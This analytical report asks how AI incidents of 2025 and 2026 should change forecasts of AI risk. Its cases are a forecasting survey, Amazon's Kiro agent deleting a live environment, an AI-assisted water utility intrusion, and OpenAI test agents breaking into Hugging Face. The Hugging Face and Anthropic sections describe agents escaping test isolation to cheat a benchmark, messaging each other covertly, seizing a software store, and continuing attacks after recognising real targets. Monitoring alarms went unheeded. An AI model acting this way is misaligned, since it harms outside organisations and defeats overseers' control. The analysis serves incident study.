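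The researchers first interviewed 24 people, mostly specialists in AI or its risks, about events that would change their forecasts, and turned the answers into 75 precisely worded questions. Eight superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) and 11 experts who were worried about AI then considered a selection of the questions. The superforecasters on average put the risk of extinction at 0.25%, while the experts put it at about 17%. Both groups estimated how likely each event was and what their forecast of extinction would be if it happened.

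The answers have to fit together:

forecast now = (chance of event × forecast if it happens) + (chance of no event × forecast if it does not)

One event the experts considered was developers trying to disable an expensive AI system by 2050 because it had sought power, for example by hacking or taking over a bank account. They gave this a 54% chance. They would raise their forecast of extinction from 17% to about 24% if it happened, and lower it to about 10% if it didn't.

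The formula also limits how much an expected event can raise a forecast. Someone who thinks an event is 66% likely cannot consistently plan to multiply the forecast by more than about 1.5 (1 ÷ 0.66) when it happens. People who already expect AI incidents have partly accounted for them in their forecasts.

The events closest to warning shots had these average effects:

| Event | Superforecasters: chance of event | Superforecasters: risk multiplied by | Experts: chance of event | Experts: risk multiplied by |
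|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shuts many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs, by 2030 | 16% | 13.4 | 37% | 1.9 |
| A leading company's AI behaves deceptively, by 2030 | 32% | 3.2 | 66% | 1.1 |
| Developers try to disable an AI that has sought power, by 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 54% | 1.4 |
| AI causes over a million deaths and the response is inadequate, by 2050 | 6% | 23.2 | Not asked | Not asked |

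The 13.4 in the first row is misleading because one extreme answer inflated it. One superforecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance and said it would raise the risk of extinction a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 10%. The other seven, on average, would not have changed their forecasts. One extreme answer also inflated the figure for a million deaths. Most of the forecasters expected most warnings to change their forecasts only a little. Across all the events set for 2030, the middle half of the superforecasters' multipliers ran from 1 to 1.5, and the middle half of the experts' from 1 to 1.2.

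The superforecasters and the experts would also remain far apart. A superforecaster who tripled a 0.25% estimate after a case of AI deception would still be below 1%. The experts' largest average multiplier, 4.2, was for a set of conditions rather than an incident: high spending on AI, agreement among specialists that making AI safe is very difficult, and too little attention from politicians.

Infrastructure appears in some questions. An AI that broke into a power plant's control system would count as seeking power if its developers then tried to disable it, but so would six other kinds of behaviour, so the multiplier is not specific to infrastructure. Another of the 75 questions was about an AI accident that killed more than 100 people or cost more than $1 billion. Later analyses also had to be unable to attribute the accident entirely to human error or malice, so the forecast depends on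 how analysts explain the accident. That question did not make it into the main survey, which included nothing resembling an ordinary failure of a narrow model.

McCaslin and colleagues warn against relying much on these figures. The groups were tiny, and their members were chosen partly for their opposing views. Forecasters' initial answers often broke the rules of probability. People may also wrongly predict what they will believe after an event, and the first of these questions will not be settled until 2030.

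It is unclear whether superforecasters' or specialists' reactions deserve more trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions that had been settled by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall. That is a reason not to dismiss either group, though accuracy over three years is weak evidence that forecasts about 2100 will be accurate.

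### Opinion before and after the incidents of 2026

Between July 2023 and early 2024, two of the superforecasters raised their estimates of extinction risk, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether events or working through the scenarios had changed the forecasters' minds. Anyone who compares opinion before and after the AI incidents of 2026 faces the same difficulty on a larger scale.

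Robotaxis stopped in Wuhan in March, reports of AI-assisted attacks on utilities appeared in August, and the American outages came in November. If concern rose between a poll in January and another in December, the rise could be a response to any of these incidents or to other AI news that year. Even two polls taken just before and just after one incident would not show for certain that it changed people's views, because some respondents would never have heard of it.

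Sampling error also makes small shifts in opinion hard to detect. With 1,000 respondents in each poll and opinion split about evenly, the difference between two polls has a margin of error of more than four percentage points. If an incident changed the minds of one person in fifty, the shift would probably not show up. Small changes in wording can move answers by as much. Also, a question about whether AI is developing too fast does not measure how likely people think a catastrophe is.

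Early reactions also reflect the first explanation people hear. A poll taken during the November outages would have recorded the views of people who suspected AI, regardless of what investigators later found.

Asking the same people repeatedly removes some of this noise. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does this with AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported on the first repeat of a question from the summer of 2025. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the next round, in which the institute asked the panel about the chance that AI would directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity, and separately about a smaller harm caused by AI.

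Repeated forecasts can show who changed their minds and when, but they can't isolate the effect of one incident, because everyone on the panel lives through the same events. A better test would give a randomly chosen half of the panel an accurate account of an incident that few of them knew about, then ask everyone for the same forecasts. This would test reactions to an actual failure and keep the comparison group that makes the Ezal experiment useful.

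### What a faulty demand forecast could reveal

Suppose a utility uses a narrow model to forecast the next day's electricity demand and schedules its power stations to match. On a hot day the model forecasts 20,000 megawatts, but customers want 22,000. The utility has 1,500 megawatts in reserve, so it is 500 short and has to cut off some neighbourhoods. Investigators find that the model's training data came from years with fewer data centres and air conditioners. How much should this failure change anyone's view of AI agents?

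Whether a power cut caused by a wrong AI forecast is evidence about other AI systems depends on how the error led to the power cut. Perhaps the forecast went straight into the scheduling software, and nobody had limited how many stations the software could leave switched off. In that case, the problem was excess permissions, which reflect a decision by managers rather than a property of the model. The same managers may soon decide whether an AI agent can reschedule power stations without approval, so their record with the simpler system is directly relevant. The failure is also a warning to other utilities with similar rules.

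Investigators might also find that the forecasts had been getting worse for weeks while nobody compared them with actual demand. This weak monitoring should cause more concern about agents than about forecasting. Forecasts are unusually easy to check, because meters record actual demand by the next day. When an agent changes settings or repairs software, there is often no such measurement to check its work against, and a utility that missed the easy errors will probably miss harder ones.

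Or perhaps an experienced operator thought the forecast looked low but followed it because the model had been right for years. Over-trust is a human tendency, so it can happen with any system that has a good record. It could be worse with an agent that gives fluent reasons for its choices, though the power cut would not be evidence of that.

None of these findings is evidence about whether frontier agents deceive the people who run them. The forecasting model produces a number for each hour of the day. It cannot detect when engineers are testing it or behave differently when they are not, so a low forecast is an error rather than deception. The power cut would be equally likely whether or not frontier agents are honest, so by the odds rule it should not change the estimated probability that they are deceptive.

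The same goes for goal-directed behaviour. An agent told to reduce forecasting errors might edit the record of past demand so that its forecasts appeared accurate. That would be alarming evidence about agents, even if nobody lost power. The forecasting model cannot look for ways around an instruction, so its performance, good or bad, is not evidence of whether an agent would.

Engineers train both the forecasting model and frontier models to score well on some measure, and hope that a good score means the model will do what they want. The forecasting model scored well on past data but failed when conditions changed. Someone worried about frontier models could argue that training may likewise teach agents to do well on tests without giving them the aims their developers intended. The power cut gives this argument a little support, because it is a real example of good test results failing to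 carry over to new conditions. But engineers knew long before that this could happen, and the power cut does not show that an agent would pursue a different aim or conceal it.

The resemblance can also mislead in the other direction, because a frontier agent might read the weather warnings, notice that new data centres had opened and correct the forecast. Even the lesson about outdated training data may therefore apply less to agents than to other forecasting models.

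A utility could reasonably limit what its agents can do after the power cut until it has fixed its monitoring, without changing its view of whether frontier models are deceptive. Similarly, ten years of accurate demand forecasts would be no reason to trust an agent with the scheduling software.

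## Amazon's cloud outage and the incentives to blame people

In December 2025 an AI agent at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had permission to change a live service, and it deleted the environment that the service ran on. The outage was minor, but it is useful here because Amazon and some of its employees afterwards gave the public different explanations of it.

### The deleted environment

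The agent was Kiro, which Amazon sells to programmers and also uses itself. The Financial Times first reported the outage on 20 February 2026, about two months after it happened, citing four people familiar with it. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Kiro make some changes, and it decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". An environment is the set of servers, settings and connections that a service needs to run. The outage lasted 13 hours.

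Deleting and recreating an environment is normal in cloud computing. Engineers describe the environment in a file and a tool builds it from that file, so starting again can be the quickest way to clear a fault. Corey Quinn, a consultant on AWS costs, identifies the tool as Amazon's CloudFormation in Quinn (2026), *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*. Rebuilding does little harm in a test environment, which no customer depends on, but it leaves customers of a live service with nothing to use until it is finished.

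Amazon replied in a blog post the same day, attributing the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Customers' own servers, storage and databases kept running.

The two accounts overlap more than the tone of Amazon's post suggested:

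| | Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Service | A system used by customers | Cost Explorer, in one region |
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| Kiro's part | Chose to delete and recreate the environment | A coincidence that AI tools were involved |
| Permissions | Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer | The engineer's permissions were broader than expected |
| Second person's approval | Not needed at the time | Required since the outage |
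| Another outage | Yes, involving a different AI tool, Amazon Q Developer | Yes, but not at AWS |

Amazon's post did not mention the deletion. AWS confirmed it a few days later, according to longform.social's *What really caused that AWS outage in December?* (2026), a reposted column whose writer had interviewed an AWS spokesperson. The dispute is therefore much more about what to call the cause than about what happened.

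The outage's scope is slightly less clear. Amazon's post said it affected one of 39 regions worldwide, while its statement in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* said it affected one of two regions in mainland China. Both can be accurate, though the first makes the outage sound smaller. Quinn thinks Cost Explorer went down across AWS's entire Chinese operation, which AWS runs separately from the rest of its business. Even if Quinn is right, customers lost a spending report, not the computers that a hospital or utility might depend on.

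Amazon called the claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false", but an AWS spokesperson told GeekWire that the second event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon. The Financial Times had already reported Amazon's position that no customer-facing AWS service was affected. The second event probably shouldn't be counted as an AWS outage, but it may need to be counted as a failure at Amazon that involved AI tools, since the denial concerned where it happened and not whether an AI tool took part.

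The most important missing fact is what Kiro asked the engineer before it acted. Amazon says that Kiro requests authorisation by default, but that does not establish what happened on the day. If the engineer approved a plain request to delete a live environment, that was a clear human mistake. If Kiro made only a vague request to tidy something up, the approval request was probably badly designed. Or the engineer may have set Kiro to work without asking, which would point to a decision about how much to trust the agent. This would fit a senior employee's remark to the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem "without intervention". AWS would not tell the column's writer what Kiro had asked or how the engineer had answered, although the agent trace should contain both.

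### Whether any tool could have done the same

Amazon mainly argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or with no tool at all. This is true as far as permissions are concerned. With that engineer's access, a person typing a command or a badly written script could also have deleted the environment.

But whether a person could have caused an outage like this is a different question from whether the agent's choice contributed to the one that occurred. On the agreed facts, the outage needed both the excessive permissions and the decision to delete:

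| | Permissions as intended | Permissions too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro makes a small repair | No outage | No outage |
| Kiro deletes the environment | System refuses; no outage | Outage |

Comparing the two boxes in the bottom row shows that different permissions would have prevented the outage, which supports Amazon's account. Comparing the two boxes on the right shows that a different choice by Kiro would also have prevented it, which supports the employees' account. Both accounts are correct. The table assumes that the intended permissions would have blocked the deletion, as Amazon's explanation implies. The damage at Three Mile Island likewise required both the stuck valve and the operators' error.

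The argument does have force against a broader claim, that agents are more dangerous than the people they replace. Suppose engineers with excessive permissions delete a live environment once in every 10,000 repairs when they work by hand, and five times in 10,000 when they use an agent. These figures are invented. Four out of every five outages with the agent would then be additional ones:

(5 − 1) ÷ 5 = 80%

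If the two rates were equal, the agent would add no outages per repair, and its involvement in any one outage would be a coincidence in roughly the sense Amazon meant. Its choice would still have helped cause that outage, just as a person's would have.

Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of mistakes being more common with AI tools. This is the right comparison, but the company gave no figures, and when failures are rare it could easily see no such evidence even if AI tools did make mistakes more common. At the higher of the two invented rates, a company that used agents for 2,000 repairs would still have about a 37% chance of seeing no such outage. The total number of outages can also rise while the rate stays the same, if agents let engineers make many more changes.

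People and agents may also be held back by different things. An engineer about to delete a live service might hesitate or ask a colleague, even when the system would allow the deletion. The AWS spokesperson said that the engineer had believed the permissions were narrower than they were. Such a mistake matters much more when an agent with the same access is choosing what to do than when the engineer is only making a small repair by hand. Access rules that worked tolerably well for cautious people may therefore be too loose for agents, so other companies have reason to check theirs, whatever they blame for the outage.

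After the outage AWS required a second person to review access to live systems, and it gave staff more training. The Decoder thought that adding these safeguards sat uneasily with the claim of user error. I would not put much weight on that, 

because a second reviewer can catch a person's mistake as well as an agent's. The safeguard suits either explanation.

### Further incidents in 2026

In early March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four severe incidents in a week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for about six hours. The episode gives a rare view of an explanation changing inside a company, though an online shop is not critical infrastructure. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document prepared for a meeting about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the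 third quarter of 2025. Somebody removed the reference before the meeting. The Financial Times had seen both versions, and Fortune (2026) reported that CNBC had also seen documents with the original wording.

The deletion looks bad, but whoever drafted the document may have guessed at a pattern that colleagues then found to be wrong. Without knowing the reason for the edit, we can tell that someone at Amazon suspected AI, but not whether they were right.

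In a second rebuttal, Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that one incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless described the cause as "unrelated to AI" and said that its systems had let a user's error spread further than it should have. That is hard to accept, because if the engineer acted on wrong advice from the tool, the advice was a contributing cause, along with the old wiki and the weak safeguards.

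The newspapers' version had problems as well. NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, reported that Amazon's AI assistant Q was partly responsible for an incident on 2 March in which Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. Amazon lost another 6.3 million orders in an outage on 5 March, which, according to the documents, happened because someone released a change without going through the formal approval process. On those figures, the incident linked to AI accounted for less than 2% of the orders lost on the two days, so it would be mostly wrong to say that AI broke Amazon's website that week.

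The two sides also disagreed about the remedy. Tom's Hardware relayed a report that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes, but Amazon denied introducing new approval rules for engineers who work with AI. NDTV described a 90-day "code safety reset" that required two people to review changes to about 335 important systems before release. If the reset applied to all changes, whether or not AI helped write them, Amazon's denial could be narrowly true even though engineers using AI faced new checks.

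In July, AWS showed customers inflated estimates of their bills, some of them over a quadrillion dollars. AWS said a configuration change had gone wrong (The Stack, 2026). Alarms detected the problem within eight minutes but did not alert the engineers, who learned of it from customers four and a half hours later. Nothing in AWS's explanation suggests that AI was involved. But AWS did not say who or what made the change, and "configuration change" would be accurate whether it was an engineer, a script or an agent.

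Amazon kept using agents despite this. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, August 2026) describes how the team that runs Kiro's own servers uses an agent to diagnose faults. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read information. The rest might change something, but they are few enough for people to check, and the team can put controls on them. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, November 2026) reports that Amazon's guidelines now put results for customers above how much AI its engineers use. Amazon seems to have concluded that it should control agents' access more carefully, which is a real but modest change in its risk assessment.

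### What each party stands to lose

Amazon sold the agent, ran the service and employed the engineer. At a utility, separate parties would usually do these things, and they would want different explanations.

A vendor wants to protect its product. GeekWire pointed out that Amazon sells agents to its cloud customers, which made a story about an agent causing an outage especially unwelcome. Quinn contrasted the two rebuttals in three weeks with AWS's handling of ordinary outages, which he thinks is very good. After a far larger outage in October 2025, AWS published a detailed account attributing it to a race condition in its own automation. Quinn often criticizes the company and writes to entertain, but the contrast is fair. Still, a company has every right to correct a false story about its product.

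How much weight such statements deserve depends on how likely the company would have been to make them even if they were false. If Amazon would have blamed user error 95% of the time when its agent had not contributed and 90% of the time when it had (again, invented figures), the likelihood ratio is only about 1.06, and the statement should hardly change anyone's estimate of whether the agent contributed. Admissions that hurt the speaker deserve more weight, so Amazon's concession that an AI tool gave an engineer wrong advice is better evidence than its conclusion that the cause had nothing to do with AI.

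Operators' incentives are more mixed. If a utility blames an employee, it can retrain that person and carry on, whereas blaming its AI agent may force it to explain why it gave the agent so much access, and perhaps to switch off similar agents. But the utility may be able to recover money by blaming the agent's vendor. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. Delta sued for more than $500 million in losses. CrowdStrike blamed Delta's slow recovery on "antiquated" technology, and its lawyers said the contract limited any liability to single-digit millions. The update was not an AI decision, but a utility and its agent's vendor could easily have the same argument, with the utility blaming the software and the vendor blaming old equipment.

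European law is about to change part of this calculation. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone whom a defective product injures can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Three of its provisions bear on attribution:

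- A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. If the company fails to do so, the court must presume that the product was defective, unless the company can rebut the presumption.
- If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume a defect or a causal link when the claimant shows that it is likely.
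- A manufacturer's liability to the injured person does not shrink because a third party's mistake also contributed.

The last provision removes some of the incentive to blame an operator. If a defective agent and a careless engineer together caused a water plant to poison a resident, the agent's manufacturer could not reduce the resident's claim by blaming the engineer. The manufacturer would still have a strong reason to argue that the agent was not defective. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not a business's lost income or damage to equipment used only for work, so it would not have helped a company that lost access to Cost Explorer for 13 hours.

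Insurance may push operators the other way. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for some professional and management cover that applies to any "actual or alleged" use of AI. These exclusions are understandable because a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once, and insurers have little history on which to base prices.

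Suppose a utility faces $10 million in claims after an outage, and its policy covers employees' mistakes but excludes any loss to which AI contributed. The insurer pays if the investigators write "operator error", but the utility could lose the whole $10 million if they write that an operator approved a bad recommendation from an AI agent, which may be more accurate. Such a broad exclusion gives the utility a financial reason not to name AI as one cause among several. The insurer has the opposite interest and may demand the agent's trace, so a disputed claim could bring out facts that nobody would otherwise have looked for. However, the parties often settle such disputes in private, so the public may never learn those facts. The utility's incentive reverses if it has bought cover specifically for AI failures, which Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has sold since 2018.

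A regulator that approved a system has its own reasons to prefer an explanation that leaves the approval intact, and the gravest precedent is the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had software, not AI, that could push its nose down repeatedly because of a single faulty sensor. This happened on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia on 28 October 2018, and the crew, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, switched off the motor that was moving the tail and landed safely. The captain left some of the most important symptoms out of the log, and the airline put the plane back into service. It crashed the next day, killing 189 people. Early attention went largely to the airline's maintenance and pilots, and Boeing emphasized both in its statement on the preliminary report. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft and delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees,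 reminded pilots of an existing emergency procedure. In December, the FAA estimated internally that without a fix the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and in March 2019 a second one crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. The FAA may have sincerely believed that its reminder would be enough for a few months, but that belief also let it avoid grounding an aircraft it had recently approved.

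Staff may have the most to lose from how a failure is explained, though they have the least control over the explanation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes this position in her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*. She argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had limited control over, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The crumple zone protects the people in the car, while the operator protects the technology's reputation. Three Mile Island is one of her main cases.

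A starker example came after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had failed to classify her correctly, and Uber disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators criticised both Vasquez and Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Vasquez's inattention was a real cause of the death, but it was the only cause the prosecution dealt with.

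By attributing the outage to "user error", Amazon implicitly blamed an engineer who could not easily respond in public. The Financial Times reported that the company wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, so an engineer could reasonably feel pushed to use a tool and then blamed for using it. But the employees who spoke to the newspaper had interests too. Amazon had announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts since October and told staff that AI would let it operate with fewer people. An employee who resented this would have been glad to see an AI agent embarrass the company.

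### AI as the convenient excuse

The same incentives can produce false alarms. A manager may find it more comfortable to blame the AI than to admit having ignored the approval process or given an employee far too much access. Blaming the AI makes the failure sound new and hard to foresee, and it shifts attention to a supplier.

Air Canada tried to blame its website's chatbot in a small claims case that a Canadian tribunal decided in 2024. The chatbot had wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and the airline argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal characterised this as a suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, rejected it, and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$800. The chatbot was one cause of the error, but the airline was still responsible. If more courts take this view,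 blaming an AI will do little to help an operator in a lawsuit, although it may still persuade the public.

News organisations and people who warn about AI have their own reasons to favour the AI explanation, because it makes a better story or a better argument. Their version can then enter the records that later researchers rely on. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, attributes at least two AWS outages to "unauthorized changes" by Kiro. The Financial Times had linked the second incident to Q Developer, not Kiro, and AWS says it happened in another part of Amazon. The engineer's permissions allowed the changes, so they were unauthorised only in the sense that nobody had meant to allow them. The monitor labels the summary as AI-generated.

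## AI intrusions at a water utility and at Hugging Face

Investigators found clear evidence of AI's role in two break-ins in 2026. At a Mexican water utility, an attacker used commercial AI models to look for targets, and few people outside the security industry paid attention. At Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, the intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Hugging Face is not critical infrastructure, and no essential service stopped. Yet within two weeks of OpenAI admitting that its agents were responsible, 15 state attorneys general and the leaders of a congressional subcommittee had written to OpenAI.

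### The water utility in Monterrey

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations and stole large amounts of government and civilian data. One target was the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area. In late February, researchers at Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the attacker's materials. They asked Dragos, a company that specialises in protecting operational technology, to help analyse the part about the utility. Dragos gives its account in *AI in the Breach*.

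The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems. After getting into the utility's office network in January, the attacker told Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to gather information about that network. Claude found a server that connected the office computers to the industrial systems. The attacker had not asked it to look for such a connection, but it identified the server's purpose and rated the server a valuable target. It then made many automated login attempts, all of which failed. Dragos found no sign that the attacker had reached the industrial systems.

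Dragos could describe AI's part in such detail because it had more than 350 of the attacker's files, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written. Claude did most of the technical work, while OpenAI's GPT models sorted the stolen data and wrote it up in Spanish. The utility alone would probably have had much weaker evidence. Its logs might have shown little more than a burst of failed logins, which an ordinary program could also produce.

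AI mainly reduced the time and expertise the attacker needed. The methods were well known, but Claude identified the link to the industrial systems within hours, and an attacker who knew nothing about such systems might have overlooked it. Dragos said that it had not seen AI disrupt infrastructure autonomously in any real attack, and that current models offered attackers no new industrial capabilities. Dragos sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it has a commercial interest in advising utilities to do more monitoring. Its statement about the limits of AI is more credible because it doesn't serve that interest.

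Claude went beyond what the attacker asked for, but in a way the attacker would probably have welcomed. The case is therefore good evidence that a commercial model's safeguards can fail to stop a criminal from using the model against a utility.

The warning reached the water industry. Dragos published its findings on 6 May, and WaterISAC, the American water sector's information-sharing centre, summarised them the next day in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026). This was far quicker than any warning the owners of Three Mile Island received after Davis-Besse. But the wider public heard little about it, and the essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* calls the whole Mexican campaign "wildly under-reported".

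### Attacks on American water systems

On 26 and 27 July, hackers attacked more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. Cybersecurity Dive later reported that the wider wave of attacks had affected utilities in at least 12 states. The attackers targeted industrial controllers and the screens operators use to monitor them. Some utilities lost water pressure or had flooding, and one in Georgia told customers to boil their water until tests showed it was safe. *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (Stengle and Tucker, 2026) reports that a water tower was all that saved one town after the hackers shut down its plant.

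People quickly assigned blame, but not to AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026) reported that intelligence agencies thought Iran was probably responsible, and that the head of intelligence at Dragos pointed to controllers exposed to the internet with default passwords. President Trump blamed Minnesota's government, according to the same newspaper's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026). The attackers may have used AI, as many hackers now do, but nobody had publicly established this.

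A separate warning in August did involve AI. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) stated as fact that attackers were using AI to write scripts for breaking into a common family of industrial controllers. The five federal agencies thought the attackers were scouting American sites and preparing to disrupt them later. They did not name anyone or explain how they knew that AI had written the scripts. They may have had good reasons to keep that secret, but outsiders have to take the claim on trust.

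The two campaigns were easy to conflate because Siemens controllers were among the devices that hackers had recently begun targeting at water and energy companies, so the same people could have been behind both. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) described the AI-written scripts alongside the water attacks and a reported four-day shutdown of a British power plant. A security specialist told Axios with "medium confidence" that the American and British attacks came from the same group, but this does not show that the attackers used AI in either place.

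*AI-Generated Exploits Used in Ongoing Attacks on U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, states that the use of AI against the Siemens controllers had already caused harm, although the agencies had warned only that it could cause harm. The monitor's entry on the Amazon outages similarly went beyond its sources.

| Case | Effect on the service | Evidence that the attackers used AI |
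|---|---|---|
| Monterrey, January 2026 | None found | Strong: hundreds of the attacker's own files |
| Minnesota and other states, July 2026 | Lost pressure, flooding, a plant shut down | None made public |
| Siemens controllers, August 2026 | None described in the warning | Five agencies stated it but published no proof |

The case with the strongest evidence of AI use did not harm the service, so a forecaster who followed only attacks that disrupted water supplies would have missed it.

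### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit security flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. OpenAI (2026) identified two of the models involved as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released that month, and a more capable research model that it never meant to release.

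The agents got onto the internet on 8 July. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of its systems to get them. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also used other people's accounts at several outside services.

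The agents seem to have been cheating on a test, not trying to do damage. In *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face says that whenever the agents issued a destructive command to the cloud service, they used a mode that only simulates the result. Most of their 17,600 or so actions failed, but the few that worked were enough for the intrusion to succeed.

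OpenAI had missed several warnings. In May its agents began leaving messages for one another in an internal software store, and some of them reached the internet without permission. One OpenAI team noticed both. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents moving around the network, and the staff on call traced it to the test but decided to let the test continue. On 5 July, after the store crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, made some repairs and resumed its security tests on 7 July. The agents reached the internet again a day later.

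The incident-response managers did not realise at the time that the agents were communicating or why it mattered. Before Three Mile Island, the NRC had likewise failed to combine what different groups of its staff knew. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

It is debatable how much this reveals about agents in critical infrastructure. OpenAI had told these models to hack, they were running without their usual safeguards, and OpenAI believes that the monitoring in its products would have caught them. A water company's agent would normally be doing a very different job with more restrictions. But nobody had told the models to attack another company. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had found its training sometimes rewarded models for getting around broken or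 unavailable tools. Tools also break at utilities, and an agent that has learned to get around them could do so in any job.

### How the two companies made the connection

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company had detected the intrusion with the help of AI, ended it and reported it to the police. It could tell from the number and pattern of automated actions that an AI agent was responsible. It didn't know which model the agent ran on or who had deployed it, but it suspected that the model was either openly available or a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed.

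Hugging Face therefore could not complete the attribution alone. It had records of what the agents did on its servers, while OpenAI had the agents' instructions and knew whose agents they were. *Who Owns This Agent?* describes this division of information.

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its network on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended and three days after Hugging Face announced it. Axios reported that agents had broken into part of OpenAI's cloud systems that same day, which may be how OpenAI detected them. While investigating, OpenAI found login details belonging to Hugging Face and contacted the company so that it could replace them. By 20 July OpenAI had concluded that the activity on its network was probably connected to the Hugging Face intrusion, and it told the public the next day.

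OpenAI wrote in that announcement that its security team discovered the activity internally. According to Forlini, Reuters reported that OpenAI realised its models were responsible only after Hugging Face's disclosure. Both accounts can be true, but OpenAI's leaves out how late the discovery came.

The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that the two companies at first described quite different routes into Hugging Face. Their later reports supplied much of the missing detail. OpenAI also asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the incident, and they published a 91-page analysis. According to Fortune (2026), however, OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That left out the warnings in May and June and the break-in at OpenAI itself. Public knowledge of those events comes mainly from OpenAI,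 though a company has little reason to invent warnings it failed to act on.

### What other developers found

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Across six of those runs, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. That is about one run in 23,500, so a reviewer who read a few hundred at random would almost certainly have found none of them.

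The earliest of these break-ins dated from April. Anthropic was able to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed. Without OpenAI's announcement, these cases might have stayed unknown, so counts of known cases may understate how often such break-ins happen. A utility that has never detected an intruding agent therefore has only weak evidence that none has got in.

In all six runs Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. That was false, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers. The three models involved behaved differently when they saw signs that their targets were real:

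- Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised in each of its four runs that it had reached a real company, and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered the possibility but talked itself out of it, and malicious code that it had published ran on 15 real systems.
- An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around a model). This is fairer than Amazon's insistence on "user error", since Anthropic described its models' behaviour at length and admitted that some of it was poor. But as with Kiro, there is no need to choose between the two labels. The open connection made the break-ins possible, and at least four of the runs would have gone better if the model had stopped when it realised where it was.

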